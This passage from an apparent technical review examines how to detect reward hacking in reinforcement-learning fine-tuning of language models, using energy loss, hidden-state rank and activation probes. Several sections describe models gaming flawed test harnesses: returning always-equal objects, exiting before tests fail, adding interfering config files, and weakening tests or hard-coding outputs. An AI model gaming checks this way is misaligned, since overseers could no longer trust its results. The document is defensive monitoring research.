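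### Answers that the prompt does not determine

Corollary 5 puts the same bound on the entropy of the answers, H(Y), which measures how varied they are. This is the basis for interpreting the energy loss penalty as entropy regularisation. Mutual information equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the variety that remains once the prompt is known. Miao and colleagues set H(Y|X) to zero on the grounds that the prompt uniquely determines the answer.

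The paper's own training runs contradict the assumption that H(Y|X) is zero. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.8 with top-p of 0.9, so the model drew each token at random from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, and one prompt could produce many answers. Whenever H(Y|X) is above zero, H(Y) is larger than the mutual information, so an upper bound on mutual information is not an upper bound on H(Y). Entropy regularisation also normally rewards variety in the answers to a given prompt, which is the quantity the corollary sets to zero.

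### The bound on the output norm alone

Miao and colleagues did not include Theorem 6 in the first version of their paper. They added it together with the remark that most of the rise in energy loss comes from a falling output norm. It drops the input:

I(X;Y) ≤ E[‖H_out‖₁²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

This theorem does depend on the level, so it looks closer to what a monitoring signal needs. The proof avoids the faulty Jensen step, but it replaces the delta in the same way and uses the same bell curve, so it has both of those errors.

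The level of the norm enters the proof only in the last step. Until then, the bound again contains the variance of the output norm. The proof then replaces the variance with the average square, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean. The result is still a valid upper bound because it is larger, but the added term has nothing to do with information. Adding the square of the average prompt length would be equally valid, and the same reasoning would then lead to the unsupported conclusion that shorter prompts make answers less relevant.

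Suppose two prompts have output norms of 6 and 8 before training, and 3.5 and 5.5 after. With σ = 1, the bound in Theorem 6 falls from 25.9 to 11.5 nats, while the tighter bound from the line before it stays at 1.4 nats.

The final normalisation supplies a more direct counterexample. Divide every raw output vector of the last block by 100. The normalisation cancels the change almost exactly, so the mutual information stays practically the same. But the lowest bound in the example with norms of 6 and 8 falls from 3.4 to −1.2 nats. (If the measured vector is the one after normalisation, dividing it by 100 and multiplying the output matrix by 100 has the same result.)

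The idea behind the theorem is sound, because a weaker signal does carry less information when the amount of noise is fixed. A similar effect appears if the bell curve is spread properly over 4,096 entries, since the correction of about 6,900 nats shrinks by about 41 nats for each 1% fall in the average norm. But the last block adds no fixed noise, and the normalisation restores a weak vector to full strength before it reaches the output matrix. Rounding errors aren't fixed noise either, because in floating-point formats they shrink roughly in proportion to the number they affect.

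### What remains without the theorems

None of this affects Miao and colleagues' measurements, which do not depend on the theorems. The slides for their conference talk do not include the theorems.

The paper, however, presents the correlation between excessive energy loss and low contextual dependency as a validation of the theory. The correlation can't validate the theory, because the answers with excessive energy loss lie above the average, where Corollary 4 gives no prediction and the formula suggests the opposite relationship. The correlation is a separate empirical finding, probably more useful than the theorem.

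Without the theorems, there is no mathematical reason to expect the signal in a fifth model, to treat a rise in energy loss as worse than a fall, or to prefer the last layer. Theorems 3 and 6 apply to "any layer", so even if they held, they would not explain why the last one gave the clearest pattern.

A team that cares about relevance can estimate mutual information directly. For each answer, it computes the policy model's probability of that answer after its own prompt and after each of, say, 15 other prompts. The estimate is the log-probability after the right prompt minus the log of the average probability over all 16, averaged over many answers. A stock refusal that fits every prompt equally well scores 0, while an answer that fits only its own prompt scores close to ln 16, or 2.8 nats. This takes 16 passes per answer and no access to hidden states, so testing a few hundred answers at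 each checkpoint would be practical. Like contextual dependency, the estimate would still score a correct refusal as irrelevant.

### Other reasons for a norm to change

If no theorem ties the norm to relevance, a change in the norm could have several ordinary causes, which a team should rule out before treating the change as a sign of hacking.

Answer length is probably the most important confounder. Reward models often favour long answers, and *AutoRule (2025)* cites an experiment in which PPO that rewarded only length performed about as well as PPO with a learned reward model. Energy loss is an average over tokens, so length can shift it if later tokens differ from earlier ones. If the first 100 tokens of an answer average 3 and the rest average 5, a 200-token answer averages 4 and a 400-token answer averages 4.5, with no change in the network. Comparing only the first 100 tokens of each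 answer removes most of this effect. Miao and colleagues trained a version of PPO with a length penalty, and its win rate still declined late in training, so longer answers were not the only form of hacking. They do not give an energy loss curve for that run, which would have helped to separate the effect of length from that of hacking.

The mix of tokens can change even when answer length doesn't. Policy models may learn to write more headings, bullet points and stock phrases, and the norm of a hidden state can differ between a line break and a rare noun, so the change in mix could alter the average energy loss. Running the SFT model on the policy model's text, as described earlier, measures this effect. A finer check averages energy loss separately for each common token, then weights the averages by the tokens' frequencies in the SFT answers.

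Sharper predictions are harder to rule out as the cause of the signal. Reinforcement learning often makes a model more certain of its next token, and the last hidden state must then point more strongly towards one row of the output matrix. That may concentrate activation in fewer entries and lower the L1 norm, but a model that becomes rightly confident about correct answers would show the same change. Teams can test this by logging the entropy of each next-token distribution and comparing hacks with normal answers at similar entropy. If the gap in energy loss disappears, the signal is an indirect measure of confidence, which is easier to calculate from the probabilities.

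The learning rate affects how far the weights move, regardless of what the reward teaches. Miao and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy model in PPO. A team that trains at ten times that rate might see the norm drift much further and reach a threshold chosen at the lower rate early, even without reward hacking. One control is a short run with the same learning rate and number of steps, but with the rewards shuffled between answers so that they carry no information about quality. If the norm falls just as far in that run, the drop comes from the amount of training.

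Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and smaller weights can produce smaller activations. Miao and colleagues do not report their weight decay setting, but weight decay is unlikely to explain their result. In its common form, each step removes a fraction of each weight equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. At their learning rate and a typical coefficient of 0.1, 2,500 steps would shrink the weights by about 0.01%. With the same coefficient, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ would shrink them by about 1%, which could matter for a signal that consists of small changes in a large norm.

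## Measuring rank and effective dimension

Rank is roughly the number of different directions that a set of hidden states uses, whereas energy loss measures the size of hidden states one token at a time. If a policy model learns to give every prompt the same kind of answer, its hidden states may become more alike and their rank may fall. Researchers had already linked falling rank to failing networks in game-playing experiments before energy loss was introduced.

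No published study appears to show the rank of a language model's hidden states changing before reward hacking begins. Findings also differ on whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers rank, possibly in part because the studies compute it differently.

### Two ways to count directions

Put the hidden states in a matrix with one row per token and one column per entry. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how far the hidden states extend along it. Dividing every singular value by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. Two common statistics summarise these shares:

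effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

With shares of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the entropy is ln 4, so the effective rank is 4. The squared shares sum to 0.25, so the participation ratio is also 4. With shares of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy is 0.94 and the effective rank is about 2.56. The squared shares sum to 0.52, so the participation ratio is about 1.92. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases because it counts every direction with a singular value above zero.

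The participation ratio falls further than effective rank because squaring the shares makes small ones almost negligible. It mostly reflects the strongest directions, while effective rank also responds to the many weak ones. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both for this reason.

### Choices that change the result

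Some researchers compute the shares from singular values and others from their squares, which are proportional to the variance along each direction when the data are centred. If (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) are shares of the singular values, squaring them and rescaling to sum to 1 gives about (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). For the same hidden states, the effective rank drops from 2.56 to 1.33 and the participation ratio from 1.92 to 1.12. Most definitions of the participation ratio use the squares.

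Centring, which subtracts the average hidden state from every row, can matter even more. Hidden states in language models often share a large common component. Suppose they vary equally along four directions, with a typical size of 1 in each, and also share a fixed vector at right angles to all four:

| Shared vector | Effective rank from singular values | Effective rank from squares | Participation ratio from squares |
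|---|---|---|---|
| Length 10, kept | 2.70 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| Length 20, kept | 1.98 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Any length, removed by centring | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If training doubles the shared vector but the hidden states vary as much as before, the uncentred statistics fall and the centred ones don't change. A team should therefore log both. A fall in only the uncentred statistics points to a growing shared vector, while a fall in the centred ones means that the variation has narrowed.

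A few unusually large vectors can also dominate the result. If 99 tokens have hidden states of length 10 and one has length 1,000, that one token accounts for 99% of the sum of squares. In the raw output of the last block, the first token of a text often has such a large hidden state. Leaving that token out helps, as does measuring after the final normalisation, which gives all hidden states similar lengths.

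The number of tokens sets a ceiling, because 300 hidden states cannot span more than 300 directions. Well below that ceiling, small samples still make the dimension look too low. For independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution, the measured participation ratio follows approximately

1 / measured = 1 / true + 1 / number of tokens

If the true value is 200, a sample of 100 tokens gives about 67, 400 tokens give about 133, and 10,000 tokens give about 196. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so real samples probably need to be larger than this formula suggests.

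Reinforcement learning often changes the length of answers, which is a serious problem for any rank computed within single answers. If a policy model's answers grew from 100 to 400 tokens, its dimension would appear to double even if nothing else had changed.

### Why to use a fixed probe text

The simplest remedy is to run every checkpoint on the same text. Liu and colleagues use 12,000 prompts with fixed answers, drawn from general instructions, mathematics, code, refusals, long reasoning and factual writing. The model processes these answers instead of generating its own, so the tokens, their number and their positions stay the same throughout training. Any change in the result must therefore come from a change in the network.

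For a model with a 4,096-dimensional hidden state, a team could take ten widely spaced tokens from each of 2,000 texts and reuse the same 20,000 positions at every checkpoint. Resampling whole texts rather than single tokens would give a fair error bar. The texts should include prompts from the training task and, if the team suspects a particular reward hack, a few answers that contain it.

Measurements on a fixed text can still miss a reward hack that changes the hidden states only when the policy model writes its own answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed probe may similarly understate specialisation on the current task. A second measurement on fresh answers, using the same number of tokens from each answer, is therefore useful, but less trustworthy than the one on fixed text.

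### Rank loss in game-playing networks

In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) trained value networks, which estimate how much future reward an action will bring, on Atari games and simulated control tasks. They measured the effective rank of the features in the layer just before the output, defining it as the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least 99% of the total. Both toy spectra above have a rank of 4 by this definition, so the paper's ranks cannot be compared with entropy-based ones.

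Rank fell as the networks received more updates, and the fall typically accompanied worse play. Kumar and colleagues attributed it to bootstrapping, in which a value network learns from targets that an earlier copy of itself produced. Controlling the loss of rank could improve performance, which is better evidence that the loss does harm than the correlation alone. But the link may not be general. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre et al., 2022) found a direct association between rank and performance only in restricted settings, and it disappeared across a wider range of training settings.

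*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla et al., 2024) is more directly relevant to language models because it studies PPO, an algorithm also used to fine-tune them. On Atari and simulated control tasks, the feature rank of the policy network fell, especially with more updates on each batch of experience. The decline began before the score collapsed, and it made PPO's limit on how far each update can move the policy less effective. This is probably the best evidence that rank can give early warning of failure in reinforcement learning.

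The Atari finding may not carry over to language models, for several reasons. Atari networks start from random weights and learn everything from the game, while a language model being fine-tuned starts from pretrained weights and usually changes little. The classic Atari network has 512 units in its last hidden layer, and a unit that always outputs zero directly removes a direction from the representation. A transformer's last hidden state has thousands of entries, which aren't cut off at zero. GRPO has no value network, so bootstrapping can't cause rank loss there.

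The kind of failure also differs. The game score was both the training signal and the measure of success, so a collapsing agent lost reward as well as skill. In reward hacking, the training reward keeps rising. A network that can no longer distinguish between situations may show low rank, but a policy model that has learned to exploit a flaw in a checker may need to distinguish between them very well.

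### Three language-model studies that disagree

In *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on 8,000 hard maths problems. For each answer, they took the final hidden states of its tokens, without centring them, and computed effective rank from the singular values. As both models improved at the task, the rank rose for Qwen and fell for Llama. Anyone who stopped training because the rank was falling would have stopped Llama while it was still improving.

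They also define an effective rank velocity, which measures how rank changes within one answer rather than over training. They compute the rank of the first 40 tokens, the first 80, the first 120 and so on. They subtract the average of the earlier values from each value after the first, and then average these differences. If the ranks are 10, 18, 24 and 28, the differences are 8, 10 and 10.7, and the velocity is about 9.6. Effective rank velocity rose during training in both models.

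Answer length could explain some of this. If the rank grows by a constant amount c with every 40 tokens, the velocity is c(K + 2)/4, where K is the number of prefixes. Going from 10 prefixes to 20 then raises the velocity from 3c to 5.5c with no change in how the model reasons. Incorrect answers often had higher rank and velocity than correct ones, perhaps partly because they were longer. Acceleration, which Huang and colleagues define as the average change from one difference to the next, is c/2 at any length in this example. It was also the only one of the three statistics that was consistently higher for correct answers.

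Huang and colleagues also averaged the hidden states of each answer into one vector and computed rank across answers. This rank tended to rise with validation accuracy. Unlike the rank within an answer, it is not limited by the number of tokens in the answer, but it is still measured on text that the policy model wrote. They did not study reward hacking, so they could not test whether either rank predicts it.

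Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found something closer to the opposite in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They measured the effective rank of last-layer representations in the OLMo and Pythia model families during pretraining. Rank first collapsed, then expanded while the models memorised short word sequences, and later contracted along many directions while performance on downstream tasks improved.

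Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, both increased the dimension when applied after pretraining. They improved performance on familiar data but reduced robustness on unfamiliar data. RLVR reduced the dimension, improved the reward and made the generated answers less diverse. This loss of diversity is a real drawback, but it is not the same as reward hacking, and the models that were less robust on unfamiliar data had the higher rank.

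Liu and colleagues report a third pattern. They put models through a chain of supervised stages and, in some sequences, preference optimisation, but no reinforcement learning. Their normalised effective rank uses the variances of centred hidden states and divides by the number of entries. The detailed figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B are:

| After this stage | Effective rank | Score on the latest target task | Score after brief training on a new task |
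|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.74 | 54.2 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 62.8 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 67.5 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| Safety and refusals | 0.58 | 70.1 | 60.7 |

Rank fell at every stage, and the model became worse at learning something new. Anything else that changed steadily, such as the number of stages completed, would have predicted this decline as well as rank did. Brief further training on general instructions then raised the rank to 0.64 and the new-task score to 65.2. This reversal is slightly more informative, although the general data may have raised both numbers independently.

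The paper is weak evidence in other ways. It describes a regression to test whether rank predicts later learning, but gives no coefficients or confidence intervals in the text or tables. Parts of it read like a plan for a study. Liu and colleagues measured all layers and report the strongest collapse in middle and late blocks, but the table doesn't specify which layer each number comes from. Even if the result holds, it concerns how well a model learns its next task. A team could also care about that, but it isn't evidence of whether the model is hacking the current reward.

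The results for supervised fine-tuning therefore point in opposite directions, as do those for RLVR. Differences in centring, squaring, probe text and model could explain much of the disagreement. Until someone computes all versions of the measure on the same checkpoints, there is no good basis for deciding whether an alarm should respond to a rise or a fall.

### A collapse that centred rank would miss

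In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest causal evidence about final hidden states, but they studied preference optimisation rather than reinforcement learning and did not track the rank of those states. They trained Llama-2-7B to order four possible driving responses from best to worst. On 600 new lists, the model put the best response first 99.5% of the time. Yet within 504 steps, almost every text it generated had degenerated into repeating one meaningless token, "textt". Fourteen of the 17 base models they tested collapsed in this or a similar way.

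One study compared the trained and base models on the same text, using the final hidden states that feed the output matrix. Training had shifted all the states by nearly the same vector, called the common-mode offset. This vector lowered the scores of preferred and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3. The ranking loss depends only on the gap, so it did almost nothing to stop the offset from growing.

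When Li and colleagues added the offset to an untrained copy of the base model, the collapse reappeared. Adding random vectors of the same length did not cause it. When they subtracted half of the offset's effect from the collapsed Llama-2 model's next-token scores, its share of degenerate answers on 60 prompts fell from 100% to 0%.

Adding the same vector to every hidden state does not change centred rank, as the earlier table shows. A team that logged only centred effective rank could therefore miss the change that destroyed these models. Uncentred rank would usually fall as the added vector grew, though it could rise at first if that vector pointed against the existing average hidden state.

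The length of the offset would not be a reliable warning sign either. It reached 84 in a run that collapsed on general preference data, but 114 in a run that used another loss, SimPO, and did not form a dominant token, though its answers were still poor. It was 56 in a supervised run without a ranking loss, and it reached 44 in a standard DPO run with three times the usual training, where the model still produced normal text. The offset's direction matters more, especially how much it raises one token's score compared with the lead that the base model's top-scoring token had over that token.

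Li and colleagues call the ratio of these two quantities the dose. Across 510 snapshots of untreated runs, a single token never dominated most positions when the median dose was below 1. But Llama-3.2-3B reached a dose of 2.75 and remained nearly as fluent as its base model, so a dose above 1 does not prove collapse.

The advance warning should also be treated with caution. In seven of nine model families, the token that later took over was among the eight that the offset raised most, up to 1,200 steps before it became dominant. However, Li and colleagues found this by examining completed runs, when they already knew which token to look for. Every run has eight most-raised tokens, including a healthy one. A usable alarm would need a rule for telling dangerous tokens from harmless ones, and a measured error rate for that rule.

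### Similar hidden states can go with better answers

A falling rank need not mean overfitting, even when the measurement is reliable. In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made hidden states more alike and got better reasoning. During RLVR, they compared the last-layer hidden states just before the final answer across all correct responses to the same maths problem. These states already had an average cosine similarity of about 0.84, and an extra training term raised it further.

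For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks rose from 51.97% with the ordinary algorithm (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) to 58.16%. The smaller and larger models gained 3.8 and 5.4 points respectively. Cosine similarity and rank are different but related measures. For eight vectors of equal length, raising every pairwise similarity from 0.84 to 0.95 lowers the uncentred effective rank, computed from squared singular values, from about 1.97 to 1.30. An alarm based on effective rank would have flagged a beneficial change as a collapse.

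The benefit was specific to correct answers at that one position, and it doesn't show that lower rank is better in general. A different training term, which pushed all answers apart whether or not they were correct, also beat the baseline, scoring 45.25% on four benchmarks against 41.74%. The original method scored 49.68%. Huang and colleagues likewise gained about 2 points on average by adding a bonus for higher rank and velocity. It seems that making hidden states either more similar or more varied can improve mathematical reasoning, depending on which states are chosen.

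In the ordinary run in *Right Makes Might*, accuracy peaked at around step 160 to 200 and then declined. The hidden states of correct answers stayed close together until around step 400 to 500, when their similarity dropped sharply. The drop came at least 200 steps too late to help choose the best checkpoint, and it meant the hidden states had become more varied rather than less.

Collapse of the answers themselves can happen with a perfectly correct reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that chooses between a fixed set of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

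d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose a model gives two correct solutions probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a wrong answer 20%. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both correct solutions have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side for the two correct solutions is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. The more common solution therefore becomes more likely relative to the other, even though they are equally good, as long as the wrong answer has any probability left.

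Sinha and colleagues go further and describe collapse as unavoidable even when all rewards are equal, but their equation doesn't support this. If every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the ratios don't change, apart from random sampling effects. Most real tasks have some wrong answers, though, so this exception barely weakens the argument against treating collapse as evidence of a bad reward.

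In one of their experiments, two destinations on a grid had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. After GRPO training, the policy went to the first almost every time. They also trained language models on problems with several valid solutions, where GRPO recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, compared with 44% when they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared. They did not measure hidden states, but if a policy model writes fewer kinds of answer, the rank of hidden states over those answers will probably fall, whether or not the reward is flawed. This is another reason to prefer a fixed probe text, whose tokens don't depend on what the model writes.

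### The rank of a weight update is a different quantity

Several papers on reinforcement learning use "low rank" to describe the change in the weights, ΔW, rather than the hidden states. Neither rank determines the other. If a linear layer's weight matrix has full rank, increasing every weight by 1% is a full-rank change, but it only scales the layer's output and leaves the output's effective rank the same. A rank-1 change adds a multiple of one vector to every output. If those multiples are large, that vector can dominate the hidden states and bring their effective rank close to 1.

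In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) caution that the effective rank of ΔW alone does not determine a model's quality. They trained Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights unchanged and learn an added matrix of limited rank. Accuracy was 79.3% with a rank limit of 1 and 73.1% with a limit of 64, but only 4.7% with a limit of 128. The failed runs had concentrated their updates in relatively few directions despite the higher limit. Yet ordinary training of all the weights also produced updates of fairly low effective rank, and those models worked well.

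*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, whose main result came up earlier, tests the role of the smaller directions in ΔW by removing them during training. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* calls the procedure periodic rank-1 substitution:

1. Train with GRPO for 10 steps.
2. For each weight matrix, subtract the base model's weights to get the accumulated change, ΔW.
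3. Decompose ΔW and keep only the part that belongs to its largest singular value.
4. Add that part to the base weights and continue training from there.

To build a rank-1 model, the paper also scales the retained part up to the size of the full ΔW. This matters because the largest direction holds only a small fraction of the update's total size. The rest is spread over a long tail of smaller directions, so ΔW as a whole is not close to rank 1. The experiment suggests only that one direction may be enough for most of the improvement on the trained task.

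The first run trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The second trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In both runs, the extra training reward from ordinary GRPO brought almost no gain in test accuracy, which the paper interprets as implicit overfitting to the training data.

For Countdown, memorised problems are an unlikely explanation. The public dataset has about 490,000 problems and the run used 32 per step, so one full pass would take more than 15,000 steps. Completing that pass in the run's six hours on a single GPU would leave about 1.4 seconds per step, too little time to generate 256 answers and update a 7-billion-parameter model. Unless the run repeated a small subset, most of its training problems were new to the model when it earned the reward. GSM8K has only about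 7,500 training problems, so repetition is more plausible there.

Another possibility is that the smaller directions make the model more consistent. Training reward averages over randomly sampled answers, so it rises if a model that already solves a problem half the time starts to solve it nearly every time. A test that scores only each model's most likely answer might show little difference. This would fit the paper's view that RLVR mainly improves sampling, but the extra reward would then be at least partly real improvement. Scoring both models on new problems with the same sampling settings and reward function would help settle the question.

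The discarded directions had some use. Both models trained with periodic substitution did markedly worse on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. In a separate comparison, the paper extracted the rank-1 part just once from each of five models that had already finished training. For Qwen2.5-7B-R1, the SafetyBench score fell from 77.4% to 73.2%, general knowledge (MMLU) from 74.3% to 71.2%, and instruction following from 78.2% to 74.6%.

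Most of the other models showed similar losses. The main exception was Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1, whose SafetyBench score rose from 45.2% to 66.1%. However, its training also included two supervised stages, so its ΔW did not come from reinforcement learning alone. For the models trained only with RLVR, keeping only the leading direction would usually lower the training reward and some general ability, with no gain on the test set.

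## Training probes to detect reward hacking, and choosing the layer

A norm or a rank reacts to any change in the hidden states, including changes that come with useful learning. A probe is more selective because it learns from labelled examples which direction in the hidden states separates hacks from honest answers. Probes can do this accurately, and most of the evidence favours layers between the middle of the network and about three-quarters of the way up, rather than the last layer. Whether probes can give early warning during a training run is less clear. The main evidence that they can comes from Beigi and colleagues, who built their directions from a checkpoint at which the model was already hacking often.

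### What a probe measures

Suppose hidden states have only two entries and average (3, 1) for honest answers and (1, 3) for hacks. Both averages have an L1 norm of 4, so energy would not distinguish them. If the two groups are equally spread out, rank would not distinguish them either. Subtracting the honest average from the hacking average gives the direction (−2, 2). Its dot product is −4 with the honest average and 4 with the hacking average, so a cut-off at 0 separates the two.

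This is a difference-of-means probe, the simplest kind. Logistic regression, the most common alternative, fits a weight for each entry of the hidden state and can give less weight to entries that vary for unrelated reasons. Applying either trained probe takes one dot product per hidden state.

The main difficulty is getting labels. A team that has not yet recognised a hack in its run has nothing to label, so it must take examples from an earlier run, another model, or an exploit it planted. A probe trained this way may miss a new kind of hack.

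### Building and testing a probe

1. Sample several answers to each of many prompts. Store the hidden states at a range of layers, for the last token, for every token, or as an average over the answer.
2. Label each answer as a hack or honest, using people, a judge model or a stricter checker.
3. Split the data by prompt, so that all answers to one prompt go into the same part: training, validation or test.
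4. Train one probe per layer, and choose the layer on the validation part.
5. Measure the AUROC on the test part. Then retrain without one kind of hack, and test on that kind alone.
6. Shuffle the labels, repeat the procedure, and check that the AUROC is close to 0.5.

Splitting by prompt stops the probe from memorising which problems attract hacks, but it can still learn what such problems have in common. Suppose the model hacks in 90 of 100 answers to a hard problem and 10 of 100 answers to an easy one. A probe that detects only difficulty, giving every answer to the same problem the same score, has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 200 answers. Its AUROC within each problem is 0.5, so averaging the per-problem AUROCs shows that it can't tell hacks from other answers to the same problem.

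The shuffled-label control matters because a linear probe on hidden states with 5,120 entries can usually fit up to 5,121 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. The control also shows when choosing the layer on the test data has inflated the score. With 50 hacks and 50 honest answers in the test set, the best of 48 layers would reach an AUROC of about 0.63 on average by chance if the layers' scores were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation would be smaller. The control does not detect a probe that has learned answer length or writing style, because shuffling also breaks the link between those features and the labels.

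### Labelling attempts as well as successes

Whether a probe works can depend on which label it is trained to predict. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. The model could edit both the tests and its solution in one version of the task, but only its solution in the other. GPT-5.4 labelled the final files for shortcuts such as weakened tests and hard-coded outputs. The prompts encouraged hacking by telling the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", so these hacks did not emerge from reinforcement learning.

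Jiang and colleagues compared detectors trained on two sets of labels. In one set, every attempted shortcut was a positive example. In the other, only shortcuts that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set were positive. When the model could edit the tests, detectors trained on successful shortcuts scored only 0.13 to 0.65 at ranking attempted shortcuts above other answers to the same problem. Most did worse than guessing, probably because their training data labeled failed attempts to cheat as negative examples. Detectors trained on all attempts scored at least 0.95. The gap was smaller when the tests were read-only.

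This difference matters for early warning because a policy model that is only starting to find an exploit may often fail at it, and a probe trained on successful exploits could score those failed attempts as honest.

The best single probe using only hidden states from the model's own writing reached 0.987, by averaging the eight highest token scores. A classifier using only simple features of the final files reached 0.985, and combining the two reached 0.997. Detection was less accurate before the end of a turn. An ensemble of simpler probes scored 0.65 after 10% of the last turn, 0.83 halfway through and 0.97 at the end.

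Jiang and colleagues also ran the read-only task without the sentences that encouraged hacking, and only 37 of 4,000 attempts contained a shortcut. With a cut-off set on the original test data, the best probe caught about 27 of the 37 and wrongly flagged roughly 4 honest attempts. This is encouraging, because an early warning has to work while shortcuts are this rare. But the 37 cases came from only 10 problems, and the model that wrote them had not changed since the probe was trained.

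### What Beigi and colleagues found

Beigi and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct as they trained it on programming contest problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed, but the test harness had three flaws it could exploit. The model could return an object that compares as equal to anything, end the program before a test could fail, or add a configuration file that interferes with the test tool. A complete set of tests served as the gold reward. They counted an answer as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and under 10% on the complete ones.

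The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Beigi and colleagues define sustained hacking as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations. It began near step 164, and the hack rate eventually approached 65%.

At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether there was a concrete mechanism by which it could pass despite failing the task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 5 for correctness self-assessment, proxy recognition and exploit reasoning, which the paper collectively calls PRIME (proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation).

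For the activation measure, Beigi and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. At step 200, they averaged the states that preceded high-scoring answers (4 or 5) and subtracted the average for low-scoring answers (0 or 1). They applied the resulting directions unchanged to the other checkpoints.

| Component | Layer | AUROC | AUROC on unseen kinds of exploit | Step when activations showed it | Step when answers showed it |
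|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 22 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 22 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | 28 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 34 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 96 | 103 |

The AUROCs are the highest reported for each component, and the layers are where each signal first became readable. Probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance. The directions also gave high readings when the model's answers to the questions revealed that it recognized the exploit but its written reasoning did not. These cases made up about a third of the exploit recognition that the questions brought out.

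The labels are scores for the model's own answers, so the AUROCs measure how well a probe predicts what the model is about to say when asked about a solution. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 predicts this well, but it may be less good at telling whether the solution is a hack.

This is clearest for correctness self-assessment. The judges scored how clear and well supported the model's judgement was, without seeing the test results, so a model that confidently called a hack correct could score highly. The signal appeared at step 22, but at step 40 the model's reasoning treated 82% of the fixed hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 this had fallen to 14%, and the model acknowledged that the output was wrong in 74% of cases. The early signal is therefore weak evidence that the model had detected a difference between passing the tests and doing the task.

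Exploit reasoning is closer to a warning about hacking. It appeared in the activations about 68 steps before sustained hacking, but at almost the same time as the gold reward peaked. A team could still have stopped in time to keep a good checkpoint. However, the signals with longer leads, of 121 and 142 steps, might also develop as a model gets better at discussing code.

Tracking the activations gave a warning only 4 to 7 steps earlier than asking the questions did. Beigi and colleagues give a threshold of 0.25 for the answers but none for the activations, so a slightly different threshold could remove the gap. They also average the projections of all the hidden states onto each direction. This average can rise because the model separates the cases better, or because training shifts every hidden state the same way, like the common-mode offset in the previous section. Computing an AUROC at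 each checkpoint would avoid this problem, because adding the same vector to every hidden state doesn't change the order of their projections.

### Forecasts from questions, not activations

Beigi and colleagues based their forecasting results on the model's answers, not its activations. They calculated the share of a fixed set of known hacks for which the answers scored at least 4 on all three components. This share, the PRIME score, passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. They call the threshold descriptive and say that nearby values give the same order of events.

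They also took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and grouped them by current hack rate and PRIME score. The table shows each group's hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low PRIME score | Medium PRIME score | High PRIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints with similar rates of hacking thus differed widely in how much they hacked later. A checkpoint with a high score and almost no hacking later hacked more than one with a low score that was already hacking in 15% to 30% of its answers.

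This is the study's best evidence for early warning, but the table does not control for the training step. Among checkpoints with under 5% hacking, those with a high score probably came from later in training, when a rise in hacking was closer anyway. A rule such as "stop at step 124" would have given the same 40-step lead in this run. Comparing checkpoints from the same step of different runs, including some that never hack, would show how much the score predicts beyond the training step.

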